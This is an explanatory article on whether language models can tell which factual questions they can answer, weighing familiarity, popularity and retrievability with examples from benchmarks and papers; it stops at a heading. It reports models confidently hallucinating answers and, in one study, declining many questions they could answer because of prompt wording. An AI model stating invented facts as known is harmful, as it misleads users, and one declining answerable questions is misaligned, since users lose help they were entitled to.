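# Familiarity and popularity in language models' judgments of whether they know an answer

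## How a language model can be asked whether it knows something

A know-or-don't-know judgment is a language model's assessment of whether it can answer a given question correctly. The model may state it in words, or researchers may read it from the numbers inside the model. Such judgments help determine whether a chatbot answers a question or says it doesn't know. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* that software can also use them to decide when to look something up or pass a question to a stronger model. Language models often make these judgments better than chance, but it is less clear whether the judgments depend on the model having the answer or only on the subject of the question being familiar.

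### How models store and recall facts

A language model is a neural network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It gives the same answer each time if it always picks the most likely token, but its answers vary if it picks at random according to the probabilities. The model stores what it retains from training in its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Its designers don't build in a table of facts or an index of which facts it has stored.

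The network processes a question in layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer updates. Researchers have traced in outline how a fact gets from the parameters into an answer. For a question about which sport a named athlete plays, early layers gather the pieces of the name into the hidden state at the name's last token. The following layers add information the model associates with the person to that hidden state. Later, components called attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, extract the sport and carry it to the end of the text, where the model produces its next word. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a route of this kind in two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2.

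Extraction depends partly on enrichment. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), researchers replaced the hidden states of the subject's name with versions from earlier layers, before enrichment had finished. The attention heads then extracted the attribute up to 50% less often. But enrichment alone does not determine the answer. When extraction worked, the right attribute ranked on average only about 1,000th among the candidate tokens in the subject's hidden state, and extraction moved it to first place. A model could therefore have a rich representation of a name and still fail to extract the fact a question asks for.

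### Why models guess, and how they learn to decline

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives higher probability to the actual next token in a huge body of text. A sentence that begins with a person's name and "was born on" nearly always continues with a date, so pretraining favors a date there even when the model has no information about which date is correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but the birthday is in autumn. A plausible falsehood that a model states confidently is called a hallucination.

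Kalai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Any model that generates statements can also be used to classify them, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that, roughly, a pretrained model's rate of generating errors is at least twice its error rate as a classifier. Birthdays follow no pattern, and every person has 364 wrong ones, so a model has no way to classify a birthday that was missing from its training data. In a simplified setting, the argument implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast birthdays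 with the capitals of countries, which recur throughout the data and which models rarely get wrong.

The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining. In the second stage, post-training, developers teach the model to behave as an assistant, which can include teaching it to say "I don't know". According to Ferrando and colleagues, the developers of Gemma 2 and of Meta's Llama 3.1 both trained their chat models to decline questions the models lacked the knowledge to answer. This is called abstention. It differs from refusing a request because it is harmful, although the two can sound alike.

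Most benchmarks, by contrast, reward guessing, because they count an abstention as a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues note that o4-mini achieved this by answering almost every question, and that it got more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

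Some recent models often abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall from October 2026, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The lowest figure is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A low figure does not by itself show good judgment, since a model that declined every question would score zero.

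### Ways of obtaining a judgment

The most direct method is to put a yes/no question before the model answers. Fu and colleagues use the wording "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two replies:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The score runs from 0 to 1 and carries more information than a one-word answer. Fu and colleagues call it an illusion when the model judges that it can answer but is wrong, and an omission when it judges that it cannot but its answer would have been correct.

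A second method has the model rate an answer it has already given, so the rating can draw on the answer itself, unlike a judgment made beforehand. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and its own proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability of "true" P(True). Other researchers ask for a rating in words. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models sorted their answers to multiple-choice questions into ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

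Researchers can also skip the rating and observe whether the model answers or abstains. This is the judgment users see, but it depends both on how well the model can tell what it knows and on how willing it is to decline. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models on trivia questions. The prompt told them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below 75%, and they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added one line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. The same models got between 35% and 61% of the questions right when they had to answer, so the added line must have made them decline many that they could have answered. Abstention rates are therefore hard to interpret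 without knowing how the prompt offered the option to abstain.

The last method uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, instead of asking the model about itself. Researchers run the model on many questions, record a hidden state for each, note which questions the model answered correctly, and train the probe to predict the outcome from the hidden state alone. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the hidden states carry information about whether the model will be right, though the model may not use that information when it generates text.

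To find out what a model does use, researchers work with features. A feature is a direction in the hidden states, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list of numbers, that tends to be active for one recognizable kind of input, such as the names of cities. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They can then steer the model, which means adding a feature to the hidden state, or taking it away, while the model runs:

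new hidden state = old hidden state + α × feature direction

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. If the model starts to abstain when researchers add a feature, that is evidence that the feature influences abstention rather than merely accompanying it. A strong enough push in any direction may disrupt a model, so Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random features for comparison.

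### Ranking questions and getting the percentages right

Judgments given as scores can be good in two separate ways. They can put the questions in the right order, and they can match how often the model is right.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the questions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it gets wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model answers five questions. The two it gets right have scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and the three it gets wrong have scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

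A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. A calibrated model that gives a score of 0.8 to each of a hundred questions gets about 80 of them right. A model that gives the same scores but gets only 60 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A judge can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. In the example with five questions, the average score is 0.7, but the model got only 40% right. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would close that gap but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the questions would stay in the same order.

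Language models are often overconfident but still partly able to tell which tasks they can do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. In a second experiment, the models were offered nine coding jobs one at a time, and each job they accepted earned a dollar if they succeeded and cost a dollar if they failed. The model could do half of the jobs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the offers, which raised its profits, although it got no better at telling which jobs it could do.

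The pattern persists in newer systems. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), six models judged whether texts contained hallucinations. Their confidence separated their correct verdicts from their errors with an average AUROC between 0.67 and 0.73. The two GPT-6 models were the most overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

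Ranking seems to require a reasonably large model. Fu and colleagues computed the yes/no score for open Qwen2.5 models on factual questions. The AUROC was 0.52, barely above guessing, for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.82 for the largest (32 billion).

### The optimistic view and the doubt about it

The optimistic view of these judgments goes back to Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and the answers it gave a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than its answers overall. They then asked whether a model could learn to predict its own success from the question alone. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know".

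To train the predictor, they used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They had the model answer each question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If 20 of the answers were right and 10 wrong, the training data included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They gave the network a small extra output that read the last token of the question and returned a probability, and they trained this output together with the whole model. P(IK) is more than a probe because its training could also change the hidden states it reads.

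On trivia questions it had not seen, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated. Without further training on other tasks, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic and 0.687 on writing Python functions, but only 0.606 on guessing the missing last word of a passage, where its scores were uniformly too low. Its scores also changed with information in the prompt. The model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Placing a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%.

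Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the predictor had learned what its own model knows or only how hard a question is in general. They trained predictors for two models, A and B, which had the same design but different pretraining data, and looked at the questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. Each predictor gave higher scores on average to the questions that only its own model got right, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

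They also trained each model to predict which questions the other could answer. Model B predicted A's results as well as A itself did, with an AUROC of 0.863 in both cases. B predicted its own results slightly better than A did, with 0.872 against 0.846. The two models got many of the same questions right, which limited how much a predictor could show knowledge specific to one of them. Even so, most of a predictor's success did not depend on which model it started from.

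A model judging whether it knows an answer may mainly be responding to how familiar the question's subject seems, rather than to whether it can retrieve that answer. Models tend to know more about familiar subjects, so judgments based on familiarity would beat chance on an ordinary quiz. They would still be wrong when the question asks for an obscure detail about a famous person, or for a fact the model has stored about someone little known.

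## Familiarity, popularity and retrievability, and the skeptical argument

Testing that suspicion requires distinguishing three properties. Popularity is how much attention an entity (a named thing, such as a person, film or company) gets in the world or in text. Familiarity is how strongly a particular model recognizes an entity or a question, regardless of what the model can recall about it. Retrievability is whether a particular model can produce the correct answer to a particular question from its parameters.

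### How the three properties differ

Researchers usually estimate popularity from views of an entity's Wikipedia page or from how often its name appears in training data. These estimates can disagree. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted mentions of 2,000 entities in the training data of the open OLMo models. The counts had an average rank correlation of 0.76 with page views, but only 0.10 among the rarest entities (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

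One way to measure a model's familiarity with a name is by the probability it assigns to that name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) averaged the log-probability of each token in a name, presented without a question. This average rose with page views in all 22 models tested, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, so the same level of public attention can correspond to different degrees of familiarity in different models. The measure is imperfect because a name made of common words may be probable even if the training data never mentioned its owner.

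Measuring retrievability requires a rule for when a model counts as able to answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, had 13 models answer each question eight times, and required more than half of the gradable answers to be right. They also tested whether a model had stored a fact, by giving it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and asking it to complete the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. But for roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts, they had stored the fact and still failed at least one of four plain questions about it. That share fell to 11–12% when the models could write out reasoning before answering. A model can therefore have a fact in its parameters and still be unable to retrieve it for a given question under given conditions.

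Any one of the three properties can change while the other two stay the same. If a little-known singer wins a major prize after a model's training has ended, her popularity jumps, but the model recognizes her name no better and gives the same answers about her. If developers train the model further on documents that often mention a town but never its founder, the town may become more familiar to the model, while its popularity stays the same and the model still can't retrieve the founder's name. Retrievability can also differ between two questions about the same subject. In *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026), a Qwen model averaged 0.72 on questions about the identity of 19 companies, such as their stock symbols and industries, but 0.42 on questions about their past revenue.

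Retrievability can also change with model size while signs of recognition hardly change. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared four models from the Polish Bielik family. In all four, activity inside the network distinguished 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones almost perfectly. Brzezinka then asked each model five times to say in one sentence who each famous athlete was. The smallest model gave five fully correct answers for none of the athletes, and the larger ones did so for 2, 10 and 19. Under more lenient grading, the counts for the four models were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models carried a signal of recognition for many athletes they could not reliably describe.

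Familiarity and retrievability combine in four ways. The same question can fall into different combinations for different models, so each example below includes an assumption about the model's answer.

| Subject | Answer | Example | Verdict from familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Retrievable | "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" The model correctly answers Mary Lee Pfeiffer. | "Yes", correctly |
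| Familiar | Irretrievable | "In which city was Barack Obama born?" The model answers Chicago instead of Honolulu. | "Yes", wrongly |
| Unfamiliar | Retrievable | "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The model correctly answers Oasis. | "No", wrongly |
| Unfamiliar | Irretrievable | "In which city was Brenda Johnston born?" The model guesses Portland. | "No", correctly |

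The Obama and Johnston examples come from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Obama's name often appears near Chicago in training text, and a model may use that link to answer a question about his birthplace. Only the two middle rows can show whether a model's judgments follow familiarity or retrievability, because both lead to the same verdict in the other rows.

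### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

A model may recall a fact linking two names when asked about one of them but not when asked about the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name him when asked who her son was.

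These results do not by themselves separate familiarity from retrievability. Mary Lee Pfeiffer is much less famous than her son, so a judge that used only familiarity would be right about both questions.

Another of their experiments removed this difference by training GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The researchers wrote each fact in 30 ways, keeping the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model could supply the name from the description in 96.7% of tests, but the description from the name in only 0.1%. A difference in exposure cannot explain the gap, because the name and description had appeared in the same sentences. An inability to reverse statements cannot explain it either, because models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues suggest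 that training on "A is B" changes how the model represents A, so that A helps to predict B, but need not change how it represents B.

Later work supports the idea that word order in training causes the effect, and shows that the effect is not inevitable. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues improved reversed recall in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by also training models on text with the word order reversed but names left intact. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), accuracy became nearly the same in both directions once the training data contained both orders.

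The gap is smaller in recent models. Calderon and colleagues found that, for facts it had stored, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in the reverse direction. Reasoning before answering cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the link in both directions but cannot always recall it. A model given the options may instead be checking each one in the original direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) offer some support for this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They found signs that the two directions were stored separately, even in models whose training had largely overcome the problem. On either account, whether a model can retrieve an answer depends on which name the question starts from.

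### The familiarity reading as an argument

The familiarity reading is the claim that know-or-don't-know judgments track familiarity and not retrievability. There is a similar idea in psychology. Fu and colleagues cite Asher Koriat's theory that people do not read the feeling of knowing something directly from memory, but infer it from whatever cues are accessible. For language models, the argument has four premises:

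1. In ordinary question sets, familiar subjects are also the ones with retrievable answers.
2. A judge that detects only familiarity therefore scores well on those sets.
3. Where familiarity and retrievability come apart, models' judgments follow familiarity.
4. Inside the model, a signal that it recognizes the subject helps to decide whether it answers.

The conclusion is that good scores on ordinary question sets do not show that a model's judgments draw on retrievability. The first two premises are enough to support this, because a score that familiarity alone could produce is not evidence of anything more. The third and fourth premises support the further claim that familiarity is what models actually use.

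### A worked example

Suppose a test has 50 questions about famous subjects and 50 about obscure ones, and a model can answer 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. A judge predicts that the model can answer every question about a famous subject and none about an obscure one. The judge is right about 40 questions in each group, or 80% of the time.

The AUROC compares each of the 50 answerable questions with each of the 50 unanswerable ones, which gives 2,500 pairs. A tie counts as half.

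- In 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs, the answerable question has a famous subject and the unanswerable one has an obscure subject. The judge ranks these correctly.
- In 40 × 10 + 10 × 40 = 800 pairs, both subjects are famous or both are obscure. The judge gives both questions the same score, so these are ties.
- In 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, the answerable question has an obscure subject and the unanswerable one has a famous subject. The judge ranks these the wrong way round.

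AUROC = (1,600 + 0.5 × 800) / 2,500 = 0.80

Within the famous subjects, and within the obscure ones, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC for each group is 0.5. The judge's scores don't separate the questions about a famous person that the model can answer from those it can't, although its overall AUROC looks respectable.

Calibration would not expose the problem either. A judge that scored every famous subject 0.8 and every obscure one 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated, because the model correctly answers 80% of the questions about famous subjects and 20% of those about obscure ones.

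The overall AUROC also changes little when a judge has some access to retrievability. Suppose a second judge still ranks every famous subject above every obscure one, but also ranks the questions within each group with an AUROC of 0.7. Its overall AUROC is (1,600 + 0.7 × 800) / 2,500, or about 0.86, which is only 0.06 higher than the first judge's. A test with 25 answerable questions in each group would separate the two judges more clearly, since the first would then score 0.5 overall.

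### Evidence that would support or sink each premise

The easiest premise to check is that a model can retrieve answers more often for familiar subjects. It would fail for a question set on which a model answered equally well about familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Using popularity as a stand-in for familiarity, Cheang and colleagues found that Llama 3 answered correctly for 5% of the least-viewed subjects and 52% of the most-viewed ones. The link may be less simple in other models. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled more of the facts about popular entities than about obscure ones, but a smaller share of its statements about the popular ones was correct.

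A judge that relies on familiarity is certain to do well if familiarity is linked strongly enough to correct answers. How much of a model's actual score this explains has to be measured. If familiarity alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 on a test where the model's own judgments reached 0.85, it would explain little of the model's success. Other shortcuts have nothing to do with familiarity. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that a model may do well on science and badly on history, so that the topic of a question predicts whether the answer will be right. Yes/no questions are also easier to get right by luck than open-ended ones.

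The most contested premise is that judgments follow familiarity when familiarity and retrievability differ. An AUROC near 0.5 among equally familiar subjects would support this premise, and one well above 0.5 would count against it. Cheang and colleagues tested methods for detecting Llama 3's wrong answers. The AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93 when the wrong answer had no strong learned link to the subject, but only between 0.48 and 0.69 when it did. Fu and colleagues found that teaching seven models new facts made all of them more accurate but made the judgments of six worse. Judgments can therefore fail to reflect changes in retrievability, although this result alone does not show that they follow familiarity instead.

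To test the claim about mechanism, researchers have to intervene in the model. When Ferrando and colleagues added a feature that marks unknown entities, the smaller Gemma 2 chat model declined almost every question in their test. If adding or removing such features had no effect on abstention, the premise would be false. The premise may hold only in some models. Brzezinka found a recognition signal that was easy to read in the Bielik models, but it hardly ever led them to decline. Their 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes included two refusals and one hedged answer.

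### A weak version and a strong version

The familiarity reading has a weak version, in which familiarity contributes to know-or-don't-know judgments, and a strong version, in which nothing else does. Steering experiments can support the weak version but cannot establish the strong one, because a recognition signal may be one influence among several. The strong version predicts an AUROC of 0.5 whenever the subjects are equally familiar, so an AUROC reliably above 0.5 among such subjects would refute it.

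Two results that appear to refute the strong version are inconclusive. Kadavath and colleagues' predictors slightly favored the questions that only their own model could answer, but the two models were pretrained on different data, which could also have made different names familiar to them. Brzezinka's probe of the largest Bielik model separated famous athletes the model described correctly from those it described wrongly with an AUROC of 0.93, but the results were inconsistent across models, and famous athletes are not all equally familiar. The probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when deciding whether to answer.

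Arithmetic is harder to explain under the strong version. Kadavath and colleagues' predictor did very well on arithmetic problems, which have no named subject to recognize. A defender could limit the claim to questions about entities, or argue that some kinds of problem are themselves familiar.

### Whether recognizing a name is already self-knowledge

The main conceptual objection to the skeptical argument is that a judgment based on familiarity already reflects a coarse kind of self-knowledge, because whether a model recognizes a name is a fact about that model. Seo and colleagues distinguish question-side information, such as a question's topic or form, from model-side information, such as whether a particular model has stored the answer, and count only the use of model-side information as self-awareness. By that standard, popularity is question-side, because anyone can look it up, but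 familiarity is model-side. Two models trained on different texts may recognize different names, so a judge that relied on familiarity could correctly give them different verdicts on the same question.

Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out the cases in between. They found features that separated known from unknown entities, and they describe these features as potentially encoding a form of self-knowledge. They add that this does not imply other forms of self-knowledge and may be specific to recalling facts.

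The reply is that a model can know about a subject without knowing the answer to a particular question about it. A signal that depends only on the name "Tom Cruise" is the same for a question about his mother as for one about his first schoolteacher. Ferrando and colleagues labeled entities, not individual questions, so predicting their labels cannot show that a feature distinguishes the questions a model can answer from those it cannot.

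Work on models that answer questions about images also suggests that the two kinds of knowledge are distinct. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested separately whether a model recognized the thing in a picture and whether it could answer a factual question about it. Probes predicted recognition best from the hidden state at the end of the image, but predicted correct answers better from hidden states at the end of the prompt.

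It is also uncertain whether models report even their own familiarity. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked models which of two entities they recognized better and ranked the entities from the replies. Each model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely a panel of 36 models recognized the entities, but at about 0 with the model's own record of stating correct facts about them. The second comparison covered only entities the model demonstrably knew, which left less variation for a ranking to capture. If the pattern holds more generally, the objection is much weaker, because the models would be reporting which names are famous rather than which ones they themselves recognize.

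## How popularity relates to what models know and claim to know

The first premise of the familiarity reading is that models can answer more questions about familiar subjects than about unfamiliar ones. Researchers have mostly tested this using popularity, which they can measure without access to a model. The standard test comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022). Most questions in the sets then in use were about famous subjects, so researchers could not use those sets to measure how well models answered questions about obscure ones.

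### PopQA and the effect of model size

To cover a wider range, Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They started from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as a film, "director" and a person's name. They drew facts at random from 16 relations and used a fixed template to turn each one into a question. They measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

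Among ten models from the GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3 families, GPT-3 was the most accurate, getting 35% of the questions right. Accuracy rose with the subject's page views for almost every relation. The correlation between a correct answer and the logarithm of page views was about 0.4 for the newer of two GPT-3 models, but only about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. If the logarithms followed bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, the GPT-3 figure would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.74, so page views alone would have predicted fairly well which questions GPT-3 got right.

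Questions about countries were an exception. Models answered them accurately at every level of popularity, apparently because they could often guess the country from the subject's name. For relations with few possible answers, models often gave the most common answer, such as red for a question about color. A correct guess about an obscure subject doesn't mean the model has stored anything about it.

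Larger models did better overall, but almost all of the improvement came from subjects with more than 10,000 monthly views. Accuracy on less popular subjects stayed roughly flat as model size increased. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. The accuracy gap between popular and obscure subjects was therefore wider in the larger of these models, which made popularity a better guide to what they could answer.

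These models are long out of date, and newer ones store far more facts. The gap may now come more from recall than from storage, since Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all of the tested facts but often failed to recall them.

### Using popularity to decide when to look something up

Mallen and colleagues also turned the relation into a practical rule. A model can do better on obscure subjects if software first searches Wikipedia and places a relevant paragraph before the question, but a bad paragraph can mislead the model. With one search method, lookup corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of the questions and made a correct answer wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions where lookup helped and 14% of those where it hurt. Lookup helped most with unpopular subjects, while for popular ones it made little difference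 or did harm.

Their system therefore searched only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each relation and model, choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on a development set of questions. The best version raised GPT-3's accuracy to 46.5%, 5.3 percentage points above the best method without a threshold. With another search method, the system searched for only 40% of the questions given to GPT-3. Small models gained much less, because they could answer so few questions without searching that the system searched for almost every one.

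The threshold amounts to a judgment of whether the model knows the answer, based on information about the question. It is fitted to each model's record, but applying it to a question doesn't involve running the model on that question. If two film directors have equally popular pages, the threshold gives the same result for both of their birthplaces, even if the model knows only one. Its success supports the second premise of the familiarity reading, that a judge can do well on an ordinary question set using fame alone. For the same reason, researchers use popularity as a baseline for probes.

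Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, found that larger models had trouble with rare combinations of entity and relation but could recall popular relations of less common entities. Their system used the frequency of both the entity and the relation in the question to decide whether to search.

### Why page views are a poor stand-in for training text

Page views may not reflect how well models know something, because they count readers, while models learn from what people write. Li and Shi's NameRank measures recognition as the share of 36 models that, when asked about an entity, state at least one specific, correct fact not already given in the prompt. The website tuixue.online, which tracked the availability of US visa appointments, scored only 0.39 despite a peak audience of nearly a million people. The programming project nanoGPT scored 0.78 with a far smaller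 audience. Li and Shi suggest that people told one another what the visa site did without writing much about it by name.

Page views also change over time, and a model's training text may come from before or after a burst of interest. Mozafari and colleagues found that, among the rarest entities, page views had almost no relation to how often a name appeared in the training data. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tries to improve on page views by combining them with other signs of prominence, including the length of an entity's Wikipedia page and the number of links to it. It also accounts for the type of entity, on the grounds that text about fictional characters tends to be more detailed than text about paintings.

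A name may appear often in text that rarely connects it to the answer, and even a perfect count of the name would miss this. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of trivia questions right when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

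The count is rough, since only a third of the 300 documents that Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. But it still adds information beyond mentions of the subject alone. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer rose with the number of documents that mentioned the subject.

Questions about rare facts might be harder in themselves, so Kandpal and colleagues compared the models with people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest supporting documents, where the models were least accurate. The researchers then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full dataset and once without the documents that supported a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on sampled questions that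 had originally had many supporting documents, which suggests that those documents caused the first model's success. But deleting them also removed mentions of the subjects, so the experiment reduced familiarity and retrievability together.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, counted entity mentions more precisely. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and labeled every mention of an entity they could identify, including indirect ones such as "the team". The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer was the best of several predictors of the largest model's accuracy on PopQA. It predicted accuracy better than the page views of either one or counts of passages that mentioned only one of them. The same was true of models that other groups had trained on more varied text.

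The first premise therefore holds on average, but only loosely for individual questions. Popularity predicts how often a name appears in a model's training data, but the name's frequency is a less reliable predictor of how often a particular fact appears there.

### What newer models state about famous and obscure subjects

Popularity still predicts recognition in recent models. Li and Shi asked their 36 models about 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, and compared the results with how often people viewed each event's Wikipedia page in its first year. The models produced a specific, correct fact 61% of the time for the least-viewed tenth of events and 95% of the time for the most-viewed tenth. Peak daily views mattered more than how long the interest lasted, perhaps because people write most about an event when attention is highest.

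*Beyond Questions* gives a less uniform picture. Instead of setting questions, its designers asked models to state everything they knew about a subject as a list of short facts. They compared the list with a reference collection for that subject, made up of its Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. Another language model judged which facts matched. This yields two measures:

precision = statements that the reference supports / all statements the model made

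recall = reference facts that the statements cover / all reference facts

If a model makes 20 statements about a town and the reference supports 14 of them, its precision is 0.70. If the reference contains 50 facts and the model's statements cover 15 of them, its recall is 0.30. A model can raise its precision by making only the statements it is most confident in, and can raise its recall by making more statements.

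The designers divided subjects into three groups by how many statements Wikidata holds about them, and drew 200 subjects from each group. The results differed between models:

| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
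| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

As subjects became more famous, GPT-5.4's recall rose but its precision fell, so trusting its statements more when their subject was famous would have been a mistake. Doing so would have worked for DeepSeek V3.2. A subject's fame may thus indicate how much a model knows about it without reliably indicating whether a given statement is true. Similarly, Cheang and colleagues found that as subjects became more popular, Llama 3 gave more correct answers but also more wrong answers based on a strong learned link to the subject.

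The method may partly explain the fall in GPT-5.4's precision. The prompt suggested giving 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and five or ten for less popular ones. In a separate experiment, raising the suggested numbers increased GPT-5.4's recall from 0.21 to 0.27 but lowered its precision from 0.66 to between 0.52 and 0.55. The model may have run out of high-confidence facts and added less certain ones to fill the list.

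An unsupported statement may also be true. In the main experiment, with 20 models, the judge found that the reference contradicted 7% of the checked statements and neither supported nor contradicted 44%. A reference of about 20 documents probably covers a smaller share of what is true about a famous subject than about an obscure one. The least popular group wasn't very obscure, since every subject had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

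Recall in this test also depends on how readily a model states facts. In an earlier comparison of OpenAI's models, recall dropped sharply at GPT-5.2, which had the highest precision of the series, and recovered in later versions. GPT-5.2 probably didn't lose that much knowledge only for its successors to regain it. Low recall can mean that a model couldn't retrieve the facts or that it left out facts it could have retrieved.

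### What models claim to recognize

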